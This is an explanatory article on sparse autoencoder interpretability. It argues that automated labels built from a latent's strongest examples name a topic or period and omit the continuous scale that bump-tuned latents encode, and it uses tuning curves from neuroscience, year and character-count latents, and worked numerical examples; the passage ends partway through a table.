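# Automated labels that name a category where a latent marks a position on a continuous scale

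## Sparse autoencoders, tuning curves and automated labels

A language model turns the text it reads into long lists of numbers, and interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers mean. One widely used tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate, much simpler network that rewrites each list as a combination of a few parts, called latents, drawn from a large set. An SAE can have hundreds of thousands of latents, too many for people to inspect, so researchers have another language model write a short label for each one.

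Some latents respond most strongly at one value of a continuous variable, such as a year, a temperature or the number of characters since the last line break, and more weakly on either side of it. An automated label for such a latent may name a topic or a period and leave out the scale. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* reports that automated labels often miss the role of latents that track position in a line.

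### Activations and latents

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it holds a vector x for every token, called the token's activation. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023), an early application of SAEs to language models, mainly studies two small models whose activations have 512 and 1,024 entries. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated kinds of text, so an entry may not stand for one thing. A common explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that the model represents more properties than it has dimensions by giving each property its own direction, even though the directions cannot all be perpendicular. This works only if few of the properties are present at once. An SAE is meant to recover these directions.

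Its encoder computes one number for each latent:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so every latent is either silent or active to some positive degree. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum:

x̂ = b_dec + Σ_j z_j d_j

Here z_j is the activation of latent j on the token, and d_j is the direction that latent j adds to the reconstruction. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

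‖x − x̂‖² + α Σ_j z_j

The squared term measures reconstruction error. The sum penalises total activity, and the constant α sets the weight of that penalty relative to the error. Many later designs drop the penalty and instead allow only a fixed number of latents to be active. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) puts the typical SAE at between 16,384 and 262,144 latents, with usually fewer than 1% active on a given input.

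The loss has no term for meaning, so training does not favor latents that match human categories over others that reconstruct the activations as accurately and sparsely. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) makes the related criticism that the loss rewards reconstruction but not treating a curved, continuous structure as one object. Determining whether a given latent corresponds to a category, an amount or a position therefore requires measurement.

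### Tuning curves

Neuroscientists have long faced the same problem with cells, and their standard instrument is the tuning curve. Butts and Goldman (2006), in *Tuning Curves, Neuronal Variability, and Sensory Coding*, define it as a plot of a neuron's average firing rate against some parameter of the stimulus. The definition carries over directly. For a latent j and a variable with value v,

τ_j(v) = E[z_j | v]

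which is the latent's mean activation over tokens for which the variable has the value v.

A latent's mean activation at each value depends on which texts are averaged. Suppose a latent responds to descriptions of trench warfare. In ordinary prose, its mean activation plotted against the year under discussion would peak around 1916, even though the latent does not respond to dates themselves. Bhalla and colleagues reduce this risk by building test strings from templates that vary little except the value.

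Three shapes matter here. A plateau is roughly level over some range and near zero elsewhere. A latent that is equally active for 1805, 1850 and 1895 and silent for 1905 has a plateau over the nineteenth century, and "nineteenth-century dates" describes it completely. A steady rise means that activation grows with the value, as it would for a latent that becomes more active the hotter the temperature in the text. Its label should give the quantity and the direction. A bump peaks at one value and falls off on both sides, and a latent with this shape is bump-tuned. For neurons that respond to an animal's location, Wu, Hung and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperbolic Neural Population Geometry Benefits Computation*, use a Gaussian bump, which for a single variable is

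τ(v) = A exp(−(v − c)² / 2σ²)

with height A, centre c and width σ. An adequate label for a bump has to give the variable and the centre, and at least some indication of the width.

*How Behavioral Constraints May Determine Optimal Sensory Representations* (Salinas, 2006) describes bumps and steady rises as the two main types of tuning curve in the brain too. Salinas computed which tuning curves would best drive various families of downstream responses, and suggests that a curve's shape depends on what the signal is used for. A bar calls for much the same movements whatever its orientation, which favours bumps. For contrast and loudness, strong stimuli are more likely to lead to action, which favours steady rises. This is a modelling result about neurons, and it may not carry over to SAEs. Some of the visual cells Salinas discusses have a peak on top of a slope, and latents could also mix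 the two shapes.

### Reading a value from several cells

A single bump-tuned unit is a poor measure of a value. *Tuning in to How Neurons Distinguish between Stimuli* (2006), Inman's lay summary of work by Butts and Goldman, describes the classic example of orientation-selective neurons. Vertical stripes flashed before a cat's eyes strongly drive one set of neurons, horizontal stripes drive another, and diagonal stripes drive all of them at an intermediate level. An intermediate response from a neuron tuned to vertical is therefore consistent with stripes leaning either way, and the other neurons' responses are needed to tell which.

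The arithmetic is the same for latents. Suppose a hypothetical latent is centred on the year 1920, with a height of 1 and a width σ of 10 years. Its activation is 0.61 at both 1910 and 1930, so that value alone does not distinguish the two years. A second latent of the same shape, centred on 1935, has an activation of 0.04 at 1910 and 0.88 at 1930, so readings of 0.61 and 0.88 together point to 1930. The 1935 latent alone would also be ambiguous, because its activation is 0.88 at 1940 too.

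Neuroscientists call this arrangement population coding. Its best-known example is place cells, which are neurons in the hippocampus. *Neural Mechanisms of Self-Location* (Barry and Burgess, 2014) describes them as typically silent except when the animal's head is inside one region of its surroundings, the cell's place field. Fields differ in size and location from cell to cell, and the animal's position can be worked out from the pattern across the population. About 50 cells recorded at once are enough to estimate a rat's position accurately, according to *Neural Representation. A Survey-Based Analysis of the Notion*.

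Wu and colleagues show one way to do the estimating. Each candidate position s gets a score

h(s) = Σ_i n_i log λ_i(s)

where n_i is the number of spikes from cell i and λ_i is that cell's tuning curve. Exponentiating the scores and scaling them to add up to one turns them into weights, and the estimate is the weighted average of the candidate positions. Every active cell contributes, including cells whose peaks lie some way from the true position. The calculation needs the whole tuning curve of each cell. A list of peaks would not do.

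It may seem that narrower bumps would always give a more precise code. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, showed that this intuition is wrong, under the name of coarse coding. They considered units that are simply on or off, each covering a zone of radius r in a space of k dimensions. As a point moves along a line through the space, the set of active units changes whenever the point crosses the edge of a zone. The number of positions the code can distinguish is therefore proportional to the number of crossings, which gives, for n units,

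accuracy ∝ n r^(k−1)

In six dimensions, doubling the radius makes the code 32 times as accurate. The combination of units becomes more specific even though each unit becomes less so. For a single variable such as the year, k is 1 and the radius drops out of the formula, so broad zones neither improve nor reduce accuracy. When many values are present at once, broad zones blur them together. As a rule of thumb, Hinton and colleagues suggest that a zone should be about as wide as the spacing between those values.

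When responses are graded, the flanks of the bump also carry information. Butts and Goldman calculated which stimuli a neuron's response identifies best, given a typical bell-shaped curve. With little noise, these stimuli lay 37 degrees to either side of the peak, close to where the curve is steepest. At the peak the slope is zero, so a small change in the stimulus hardly changes the response. With four times the noise, the best-identified stimulus moved to the peak, because only the strongest responses still stood out. For a latent, the equivalent of noise is how much its activation varies across texts that share the same value. Where that variation is small, the latent helps distinguish nearby values mostly on its flanks, away from the examples that activate it most.

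Neuroscientists also tend to name a cell after the peak of its tuning curve. Butts and Goldman note that the usual label for a column of cells in the visual cortex is the orientation that evokes the most activity. This label leaves out the curve's flanks but still identifies the variable, because everyone in the field already knows that "45 degrees" is a value on the orientation axis.

Codes of this kind appear in language models. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. They found that the model represents the character count along a curve and that each latent in a family responds to one part of the curve, much as each place cell responds to one part of a room. Bhalla and colleagues plotted the responses of latents in the open model Llama 3.1-8B against the year and found them smooth, localised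 and overlapping. Dividing a curve among many local latents lets an SAE rebuild it with few latents active on each token.

### The labelling pipeline

To label latents, researchers first run a large body of text through the model and record where each latent is active. They then give excerpts that activate the latent, often the ones with the highest activations, to a language model called the explainer. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) prints an explainer prompt that marks the active tokens and instructs the model to describe concisely what the examples have in common, without listing possible interpretations. Another language model, the scorer, receives the label with further texts and predicts where the latent is active. Cunningham and colleagues scored each label by the correlation between predicted and actual activation. A label that began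 with "the number '5'" scored 0.57, and "legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19. Some versions use less compute by asking the scorer only whether a passage activates the latent at all, as *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) explains.

Nobody has a list of correct labels to compare the automated ones against. Kim and colleagues point out that language models both write and grade the explanations, and that studies with manual inspection typically cover around a hundred latents.

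### A label that is true and still leaves out the scale

If the response of the latent centred on 1920 depends only on the year, a position label for it might read "years near 1920, with the response falling to half its peak about 12 years to either side". An explainer given only the strongest examples might instead produce the category label "the aftermath of the First World War". That label may well be true at the peak, since many texts about 1920 concern the aftermath of the war.

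The label omits the fact that the latent's activation depends on the year, so a reader would expect the latent to be inactive on a cricket score from 1920, when it is in fact fully active. The label also omits the gradual fall in activation on either side of the peak. A passage about 1908 produces about half the maximum activation, even though the war had not begun. If the latent centred on 1935 is labelled "the Great Depression", a reader couldn't tell from the two labels that the latents are neighbours on one axis, or that their activations could be combined to recover a date.

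A label can also be false for the strongest examples, as "cooking recipes" would be here, and anyone who compares the label with those examples will see the error. The war label fits them, so its fault calls for a different check. Reading more of the strongest examples may not reveal the fault, because the evidence against the label lies in weaker activations and in texts that the reviewer never sees.

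Kim and colleagues already treat omission as a separate fault. Their scheme for diagnosing bad explanations includes "Missed Context", for a label that leaves out a topic, domain or tone common to the activating examples, and "Missed Syntax", for one that leaves out a surface pattern such as a shared word ending. A missing scale fits neither category well. If every strong example concerns 1920, the examples share a value, and only a comparison with texts about 1910 or 1930 would reveal the scale. Kim and colleagues also count "Incoherent Splitting", where a pair of latents divides one concept without a clear boundary, as a failure of the SAE. Two neighbouring bump-tuned latents could easily be put in this category because their ranges overlap with no boundary between them, even though they divide the scale in an orderly way.

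Bhalla and colleagues go further and argue from the geometry that inspecting directions one at a time will either recover no meaning or produce a spurious one. This seems too strong as a general claim, because their own data on days of the week contain latents selective for single days. "Wednesday" is a good name for one of these. Every reader knows the order of the days, so they can infer the variable and the neighbouring values from the name, which omits only how the response falls off towards Tuesday and Thursday. Readers would not infer a scale from a label like "the aftermath of the First World War".

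## How a dictionary covers a continuous variable with bump-tuned latents

An SAE's dictionary is its full set of latents, together with their directions. When a language model represents a continuous variable, its activations often trace a curve as the value changes. Such a curve, or a curved surface when two quantities vary, is usually called a feature manifold. Trained dictionaries tend to tile a feature manifold, meaning they cover it with latents that are each active on one stretch of the curve. Tiling uses more latents than a dictionary could use if it described the manifold with a handful of latents that act as coordinates.

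### Why extra latents on a circle lower the loss

The simplest feature manifold to study is a circle. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained small ReLU SAEs, with a penalty on total activity, to rebuild points on a circle of radius 1. Since a latent cannot be negative, the obvious solution uses four latents, one for each end of the plane's two axes, and can rebuild every point exactly. But SAEs with 8 and 24 latents reached a slightly lower total loss, with each latent active on its own arc. The loss levelled off only once the SAE had dozens of latents.

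The saving comes from the penalty. A point at 45 degrees, halfway between two axes, needs an activation of 0.71 on each of two latents, which makes 1.41 in total. A latent that points straight at it needs an activation of only 1. If n latents sit at even intervals and each point uses its two nearest latents for an exact reconstruction, the total activation averages

(n/π) tan(π/n)

over the circle. This comes to 1.27 for four latents, 1.05 for eight and 1.006 for 24. It cannot fall below 1, so most of the gain comes early. A trained SAE only approximates this ideal, because its encoder is simple and because it accepts some error in exchange for lower activity.

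Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, proved that the effect extends beyond the circle. Suppose a dictionary already has perpendicular directions that span a feature. Under the loss given earlier, in which α weights the penalty, the penalty lowers each activation by α/2 from the value needed for exact reconstruction. For a point between two of these directions, the two shortfalls combine into an error along the diagonal. A small activation s on a new diagonal latent reduces the squared error by about 1.41αs and adds only αs to the penalty, so the loss falls even though the new latent adds nothing to the span. The proof assumes the best possible activations for every input and a feature whose values are spread evenly over a sphere.

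That result does not extend to SAEs that fix the number of active latents instead of penalising activity, but Dalili and Mahdavi have a separate argument for those. If a feature's values span more dimensions than the number of latents that may be active for it, no fixed set of that size can reconstruct them all, so different values have to use different latents. For a circle with one active latent at a time, the number of latents needed grows at least in proportion to the required precision. In their experiments on synthetic data, halving the number of active latents from 64 to 32 raised the number that accounted for 90% of a 16-dimensional feature's reconstruction from about 32 to about 647. For four-dimensional features, that number stayed near eight.

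These arguments explain why there are many latents. The bump itself comes from the encoder. On a circle of radius 1, the encoder's weighted sum for a latent centred on angle c is largest at c and falls off with the cosine of the angular distance. A negative bias followed by the ReLU cuts off everything but the top. With a bias of −0.8, for example,

z(θ) = ReLU(cos(θ − c) − 0.8)

The latent is active within 37 degrees of c and most active at c, because the curve bends away from the latent's direction on both sides. If the activations lay along a straight line, the same weighted sum would rise or fall steadily, and so would the latent's response until the ReLU set it to zero.

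The same formula suggests that tiling should stop helping when features vary in strength as well as in value. Changes in strength move points towards or away from the centre of the circle. At radius 2 the latent above is active within 66 degrees of c, and at radius 0.5 it is never active, so it no longer marks out a fixed arc. This may be why Michaud and colleagues found no tiling when they let the radius vary between 0.5 and 2. The loss then levelled off at roughly two latents per dimension, one for each end of each axis. They consider variation in strength more realistic, and this variation is probably the best reason to doubt that tiling continues without limit.

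If SAEs kept adding latents to tile continuous variables more finely, common variables could crowd out rare concepts. Michaud and colleagues model an SAE as dividing a fixed number of latents among features to minimise the expected loss. In their model, the i-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to i^−(1+a), and the loss on a manifold with n latents falls as n^−b. When b is smaller than a, latents pile up on the most common manifolds. In a simulation with just one manifold of this kind, an SAE with 100 million latents learned only 3 million features. They roughly estimated a at 0.5 to 0.7 from the firing frequencies of real latents, and b at about 0.05 on hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, though real manifolds may not be hollow. Very fine tiling would also require many latents to point in nearly the same direction as a neighbour, but they found few that did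 in SAEs for the open model Gemma 2 2B. They leave open whether real SAEs have this problem.

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, analysed the same kind of loss for an idealised, unrealistically wide dictionary and found that every distinct direction in the data eventually gets its own latent. Real dictionaries have far fewer latents than that, so the number of latents on a curve, and therefore the width of each bump, can depend on the dictionary's size and sparsity setting as well as on the model under study.

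### Compact capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues give a more general account, which runs from a few shared latents to many local ones. It starts from a definition of success. Let M be a feature manifold inside a flat space of k dimensions. For a circle k is 2, although one number, the angle, is enough to locate a point on it. For a helix k is 3. An SAE captures M to precision ε if there is a fixed set S of at most k latents such that

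‖x − Σ_{j∈S} z_j(x) d_j‖ ≤ ε for every x on M

where x is the manifold's contribution to the activation, measured from a fixed offset. In words, the same few latents rebuild every point on the manifold, and the rest of the dictionary makes almost no difference. This is compact capture. Two latents can achieve it for a circle if the biases keep both of them positive all the way round. Each latent then works as a coordinate, though its activation still peaks at one angle. The strongest examples of even this latent would therefore share a value.

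Bhalla and colleagues prove that, with an idealised encoder, a dictionary captures the manifold if it contains the right directions, reconstructs accurately, and keeps the cosine similarity between any two of its directions below 1/(2k − 1), which is one third for a circle. Tiling exceeds this limit. If eight latents are evenly spaced around a circle, neighbours have a similarity of 0.71.

When more than k latents are available for a manifold, the SAE may spread them over different regions. In what Bhalla and colleagues call shattering, each latent covers one patch and the patches hardly overlap, so different latents activate in turn along the curve. The number of latents then grows with the manifold's size, not its dimension. In dilution, several latents are active at every point, covering each region redundantly, and the active group changes gradually. The total number of latents is often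 about ten times k. Both arrangements allow accurate reconstruction, so low reconstruction error is not enough to tell which one an SAE has learned.

In a synthetic test, whether SAEs captured manifolds compactly depended on the sparsity setting. Bhalla and colleagues built 48 manifolds of eight types, including circles, helices and tori, in a 128-dimensional space. Each data point was the sum of contributions from four manifolds. They trained SAEs with 512 latents and allowed between 3 and 25 of them to be active. Compact capture peaked at about four active latents. With fewer, the manifolds shattered, and with more, redundant latents also became active and each became less specific.

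Units made of several directions seem to split manifolds less than one-dimensional latents do, but they don't eliminate the problem. Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, tested such units on 128 synthetic features, half straight and half curved. The single latent that best matched a feature recovered it with an average R² of 0.36, while the best-matching block of three directions reached 0.77. Some curved features still split, almost always between two blocks, even when there were exactly as many blocks as features. The two blocks tended to hold perpendicular components of the feature rather than different regions of it, so this was not tiling in the usual sense. Jerpelea and Ananthram say they do not fully understand why it happens.

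### Years and other variables in Llama 3.1-8B

Synthetic manifolds have a known shape, which real ones do not. To see which arrangement occurs in practice, Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs on activations from layer 19 of Llama 3.1-8B. They used five designs:

- the standard SAE, with a penalty on total activity
- JumpReLU, in which each latent has a learned threshold
- TopK, which allows a fixed number of active latents per token
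- BatchTopK, which fixes that number only on average over a batch
- Matryoshka, which trains nested dictionaries of increasing size

The dictionaries had 32,768 or 65,536 latents, and the main analysis kept only SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance in the activations.

The study covers nine variables: colour, temperature, age, geographical position, day of the week, year, formality, sentence length and political leaning. For several of them, the texts come from a template such as "They are {age} years old", and the researchers read the activation at the last token. There is evidence that the model uses some of these curves. Moving an activation along the temperature curve smoothly changed the probabilities of words such as "cold", "warm" and "hot".

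To test for compact capture, Bhalla and colleagues chose latents one at a time for each manifold, always taking the one whose direction explained most of the remaining variance, and measured how well the chosen set rebuilt the manifold. Compact capture would take two latents for a circle and three for a helix. Averaged over manifolds and designs, the variance explained levelled off only when the number of latents was well above the manifold's dimension. They conclude that current SAEs are in the dilution regime. An average could hide a compactly captured variable in a particular SAE, but the responses of individual latents also look local. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* (2026), a plain-language summary by the same group, shows separate latents for the cold and hot ends of the temperature curve, with labels about cold weather and extreme heat.

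The latents for years form a more complicated pattern than a row of bumps. In most of the SAEs that Bhalla and colleagues trained, some of the ten leading latents tracked the last digit, so they were active once every ten years, while others represented the decade. A last-digit latent might peak in 1907, 1917, 1927 and so on. A position label with one centre and one width cannot describe it, because it has many peaks. "Years ending in 7" would be a reasonable label for the peaks, but it doesn't show whether the latent is also somewhat active for 1956 and 1958, or that it combines with others that represent the decade.

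Latents can also mix the two patterns. Bhalla and colleagues describe the years as lying on a helix. If each turn of the helix took ten years, an encoder's weighted sum could combine the position around the turn with the distance along the axis. A hypothetical latent of this kind, for years v in the twentieth century, is

z(v) = ReLU(cos(2π(v − 1907)/10) + (v − 1900)/100 − 1)

Its peaks fall on years ending in 7 and grow towards the end of the century.

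| Year | Activation | "Years ending in 7" predicts | "The late 1990s" predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1907 | 0.07 | active | silent |
| 1957 | 0.57 | active | silent |
| 1993 | 0 | silent | silent |
| 1996 | 0.77 | silent | active |
| 1997 | 0.97 | active | active |

Each phrase fits the strongest response but not the weaker ones. The first leaves out 1996 and wrongly implies that the response to 1907 is as strong as the response to 1997, and the second leaves out 1957. An accurate description must include both the ten-year cycle and the upward trend, which a short phrase naming a topic or a period can't do. Bhalla and colleagues also report mixed selectivity for colour and sentence length, and warn that this makes it harder to group latents by which ones are active together.

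### Character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The cleanest known example of tiling in a large model is the family of character-count latents that Gurnee and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. To end a line in the right place, the model has to track how many characters have passed since the last line break, even though its input tokens don't include character counts. The latents come from a 10-million-latent crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that works across several layers at once.

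The researchers first noticed two latents on a single word, one active at character counts of about 35 to 55 and the other at about 45 to 65. To find similar latents, they removed the line breaks from varied prose, put them back at fixed widths between 15 and 150 characters, and averaged every latent's activation at each character count. Ten latents had smooth profiles that varied strongly with the count. For most counts, two of the ten were active, one rising as the other fell.

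The latents' receptive fields, meaning the ranges of counts over which they respond, widen as the count increases. Gurnee and colleagues compare this with the perception of number in animals, which also becomes coarser for larger numbers. A label that gives only the centre of a latent's range is therefore a poor guide to its width. "About 20 characters into the line" and "about 120 characters into the line" sound equally precise, but the second latent responds over a much wider range.

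The average activations for the 150 character counts form a twisting curve rather than a straight line, even though a linear regression on the activations predicts the count with an R² of 0.985. Six dimensions hold 95% of the curve's variance. Gurnee and colleagues explain the bends as a compromise between putting all the counts on one line and giving each its own perpendicular direction. A single line would need either very large activations at one end or very small gaps between neighbours, and separate directions would use far too many dimensions. A curve in a few dimensions keeps the positions apart at similar magnitudes, which is close to the fixed-radius condition under which Michaud and colleagues saw tiling.

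Ten latents for a six-dimensional curve is more than compact capture allows, but it is still a small number. Two or three are active at a time, and interpolating between them closely reconstructs the average activations for all 150 counts, with slight kinks near each latent's direction. The model also depends on this curve. When the researchers replaced the activation's component in the six-dimensional space with the average for a different count, the model changed its prediction of whether the line would end.

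There is fairly good evidence that the size of the dictionary does not decide where the bumps fall. If it did, a position label would describe the SAE more than the model. Dictionaries of different sizes learned character-count latents with very similar receptive fields, and Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the start of the line anchors the whole series. They take this as a sign that the runaway tiling that worried Michaud and colleagues does not occur for this variable. Consistent with the similar receptive fields, Bhalla and colleagues found that latents from different Llama SAEs matched well in their activations over a given manifold, though poorly in their directions. Neither result guarantees that a variable without a natural starting point, such as hue, will have its bumps in the same places in every dictionary.

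Some latents in the family also depend on a second variable. Gurnee and colleagues show three that are active roughly 20 to 45 characters into the line. One responds at every line width, another responds more strongly on long lines, and the third responds more strongly near the end of the line. An automated labeler could label all three "about 30 characters into the line", which would omit what distinguishes them.

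Gurnee and colleagues consider it equally valid to describe the same object discretely, as a family of latents, or geometrically, as a position on a curve. Researchers can read the count from the ten latents' activations, up to reconstruction error, or from the nearest point on the curve. In practice, the discrete description breaks the computation into many pieces and interactions, a burden the paper calls a "complexity tax". The curve reduces that burden when researchers know which variable to look for. The argument that the two descriptions are equivalent is persuasive, but it applies only to the family of latents as a whole.

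Before they measured the tuning curves, the researchers themselves had dozens of latents that seemed vaguely to concern newlines and line-broken text, and they could not clearly tell them apart by reading the activating examples one latent at a time. The latents' roles became clear only after the researchers tested them on the synthetic text with known line widths.

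## How choosing the strongest examples turns a position into a category

Researchers give an explainer a handful of excerpts but not the latent's tuning curve. The explanation it can produce depends on how much text they search, how they rank and cut that text, and what they ask for. The usual choices suit a latent that is either on or off, but for a bump-tuned latent they remove most of the evidence that a scale exists.

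### From a ranked list to a short phrase

In 2023 Cunningham and colleagues adapted an existing method for labelling single neurons. They took a 64-token fragment from each of the first 50,000 lines of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and recorded a latent's activation on every token. They rescaled the activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10 and kept the 20 fragments with the highest scores. They gave GPT-4 five of these, or one in 10,000 of the original fragments, along with the number for each token, and asked it to suggest when the latent fires.

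Some later pipelines use more examples and draw them from a wider range of activation levels. The one in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* gives the explainer 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each and can take them from different levels of activation. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes combining up to ten of the strongest examples with five from each quartile of the nonzero activations, and requesting a one-sentence description.

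Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) still use the simple version in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, a study of how stable automated labels and their scores are. They use the ten highest-activating texts, a choice they describe as standard. They instruct the explainer to focus on the pattern common to all the examples and to answer in one or two sentences, or in at most ten words in one condition. The two sample answers in their prompt, "Mathematical equations and formulas" and "Python source code and programming constructs", are both categories.

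Applied work also uses top examples to label latents. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026), two researchers at Barclays, describe a monitor they built for AI agents that call external tools. They labelled a few of the monitor's latents by having a language model summarise the top-activating examples, then checked each label against the strongest activations. They treat the labels as "brief interpretability anchors" and warn against reading them as definitive names. Their check would catch a label that misdescribes the strongest examples, but not one that describes those examples correctly and leaves out the scale.

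Excerpt length matters too. The 40-excerpt pipeline probably does badly on latents that depend on longer contexts, as its developers acknowledge. For a latent that tracks position in a line, for example, the excerpt has to reach back to the last line break. English runs to roughly four characters per token, so a 32-token excerpt covers about 130 characters, with only about 65 before an active token in the middle. If the latent peaks 120 characters into the line, many of its excerpts will contain no line break, and the explainer can't work out the variable from them.

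### A latent that peaks at 1945

Consider a latent constructed for illustration, whose activation depends only on the year y that a text is about:

g(y) = exp(−(y − 1945)² / (2 · 8²))

It has a height of 1 and a width σ of 8 years.

| Year | Activation | Rounded to the 0–10 scale |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 1.00 | 10 |
| 1944 and 1946 | 0.99 | 10 |
| 1942 and 1948 | 0.93 | 9 |
| 1937 and 1953 | 0.61 | 6 |
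| 1929 and 1961 | 0.14 | 1 |
| 1925 and 1965 | 0.04 | 0 |

The latent responds noticeably, at more than 1% of its peak activation, to the 49 years from 1921 to 1969. Its activation stays above half the peak for about nine years on either side of the maximum, and above 99% for only the three years from 1944 to 1946.

Suppose the corpus contains at least 20 texts about 1945. Only the year affects g, so these texts tie for first place and fill the top 20. The explainer therefore receives five excerpts about 1945, each with the number 10. In ordinary web text, most passages about that year deal with surrenders, liberated camps, the atomic bombs or the Yalta conference, so "World War II" is the natural label. A careful person given the same five excerpts would probably write it too.

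Searching more text makes this worse. If the corpus had only one text per year, the ten strongest examples would cover 1941 to 1949 and one year beyond, and an attentive explainer might notice the numbers falling from 10 to 8. With ten texts per year, all ten examples would concern 1945. Small searches do happen. Van der Ben and colleagues looked at 258 latents of the small model Pythia-160M that were active in a sample of 10,000 short texts, and found ten activating texts for only 143 of them. The explainer may then see weaker examples because the strong ones have run out.

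Rounding removes a little more information. The years 1943 to 1947 all round to 10, while 1921 to 1925 and 1965 to 1969 round to 0, so a text about 1968 would look inactive even if it reached the explainer.

### Four causes of the wrong label

Truncation is the simplest cause. The sample includes only excerpts near the peak, so the year varies too little to show how the response depends on it. Even if an explainer correctly guessed that the year matters, the excerpts would not show how far the response extends. A latent with a width of 2 years and one with a width of 30 years would both produce five excerpts about 1945, all marked 10.

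The excerpts' topic can also mislead the explainer. Ordinary text often mentions 1945 and the Second World War together, so the excerpts are equally consistent with a latent that responds to years near 1945 and one that responds to the war. Distinguishing the two requires texts in which the year and the war appear separately, such as a 1945 cricket score or a passage about a battle in 1815. A prompt that asks for a concept also favors the war as an explanation.

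The shared topic should mislead the explainer more when the latent peaks at a year known for one event. No single event dominates writing about 1987, so the strongest examples of a latent centred there would probably cover music, sport, share prices and politics. These examples have little in common besides the date, so the explainer is more likely to mention it. The explainer could therefore label a family of year latents with events for the famous years and decades for the years in between, and someone reading the labels might not realise that the latents belong together.

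Context can produce the same label even when the corpus has plenty of texts about 1945 that never mention the war. Because the directions for different properties are not all perpendicular, some other property of the text can add a little to the latent's activation. Let w be 1 for texts about war and 0 for all others, and suppose the activation is

a(y, w) = g(y) + 0.05 w

A war text about 1943 now scores 1.02, while a text about a wedding in 1945 scores 1.00. War texts from 1943 to 1947 outrank every text on any other subject. If the corpus contains 20 of them, they fill the top 20, however many texts about 1945 weddings it also contains. The year moves the activation between 0 and 1, and the war adds only 0.05, but the top of the ranking depends on the war because the curve is almost flat at its peak. Something similar could happen with real latents. One of the character-count latents in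 Claude 3.5 Haiku responds more strongly on long lines, so its top examples would come disproportionately from them, and an explainer might conclude that the latent responds only to line length.

The remaining cause is that the explainer labels each latent separately. A neighbouring latent with the same width might peak at 1941. Its strongest examples would concern 1940 to 1942, and "World War II" would fit them just as well, so both latents would get the same label.

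McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, counted how often latents share a label in human annotations of 722 latents from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. The annotators used only 235 distinct labels, and 82.1% of the latents shared theirs with at least one other. "Plural nouns" alone covered 101 latents. Knowing a latent's label still left 2.85 bits of uncertainty about which latent it was, equivalent to choosing among about seven equally likely candidates. The labels averaged three words. The annotators also wrote notes on 70 latents, and 39 of these notes contained a hedge such as "mostly" or "except", which suggests that the annotators knew the short label left something out.

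These figures show that a label can be accurate without identifying one particular latent. They are weaker evidence about position on a scale, because many of the latents that share a label are in different layers or different models, and the most common labels are about grammatical number. McCann expects automated labels to be shared by several latents at least as often as human ones, but did not test this.

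### What the weaker examples carry

Like a neuron, a latent with little noise distinguishes nearby values mainly on the sloping sides of its activation curve. The constructed latent's activation changes by less than 0.01 between 1945 and 1946, but by 0.075, about ten times as much, between 1953 and 1954.

Butts and Goldman put this in terms of uncertainty. Let H[Θ] be the uncertainty about a stimulus before anyone observes the neuron, and H[Θ|r] the uncertainty that remains after a response r. The specific information of that response is

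i(r) = H[Θ] − H[Θ|r]

A response is informative if only a few stimuli could have caused it. To find how well the neuron encodes a particular stimulus θ, they average i(r) over the responses that θ evokes:

SSI(θ) = Σ_r p(r|θ) i(r)

Stimulus-specific information can be high for two reasons. On the steep flanks of a tuning curve, neighbouring stimuli evoke clearly different responses, which allows fine discrimination. The response at the peak stands out from the background, so stimuli near the peak can be coarsely discriminated from everything else. High noise blurs the differences between neighbours, so it shifts the best-encoded stimulus from the flanks to the peak.

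At low noise, their model neuron best encoded stimuli about 1.2 widths from its peak. For the constructed latent, that distance corresponds to roughly 1935 and 1955, where its activation is 0.46, too low for texts about those years to enter the top 20. The label "World War II" fairly describes the latent's use in coarse discrimination, since it points to texts that stand out from the rest, but it omits the latent's use in telling 1950 from 1955.

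A label based on the peak loses less information when a latent's activation varies widely among texts that share a value, because the peak is then the most informative part of the curve. This is a serious objection to overemphasizing the flanks, but it is weaker for latents that work as a group. Butts and Goldman also studied four wind-sensitive neurons in the cricket and asked how much information is lost when one is removed. At the measured noise level, that neuron contributed most on its flanks. At three times the noise, it contributed most where its curve crosses those of its neighbours, and only at five times the noise did it contribute most at its peak. In isolation, the same neuron already encoded stimuli at its peak best at three times the noise. Pooling several neurons averages out some of the noise, so the flanks stay useful at higher noise levels.

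Which values a latent seems most informative about also depends on the measure used. Yarrow and Seriès (2015), in *The influence of population size, noise strength and behavioral task*, point out that Fisher information, a common alternative, is greatest where the tuning curve is steepest, while stimulus-specific information is greatest at the peak in small, noisy populations. To find out which case applies to a latent, researchers would have to measure its average activation at each value and the spread around that average, and the strongest examples provide neither.

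### What the whole activation range would cure

An obvious remedy is to show the explainer examples from every level of activation. Take a corpus with equal numbers of texts for every year, and count activations below 1% as zero. The constructed latent's quartiles then look like this:

| Quartile of activation | Years |
|---|---|
| Strongest | 1939–51 |
| Second | 1933–38 and 1952–57 |
| Third | 1927–32 and 1958–63 |
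| Weakest | 1921–26 and 1964–69 |

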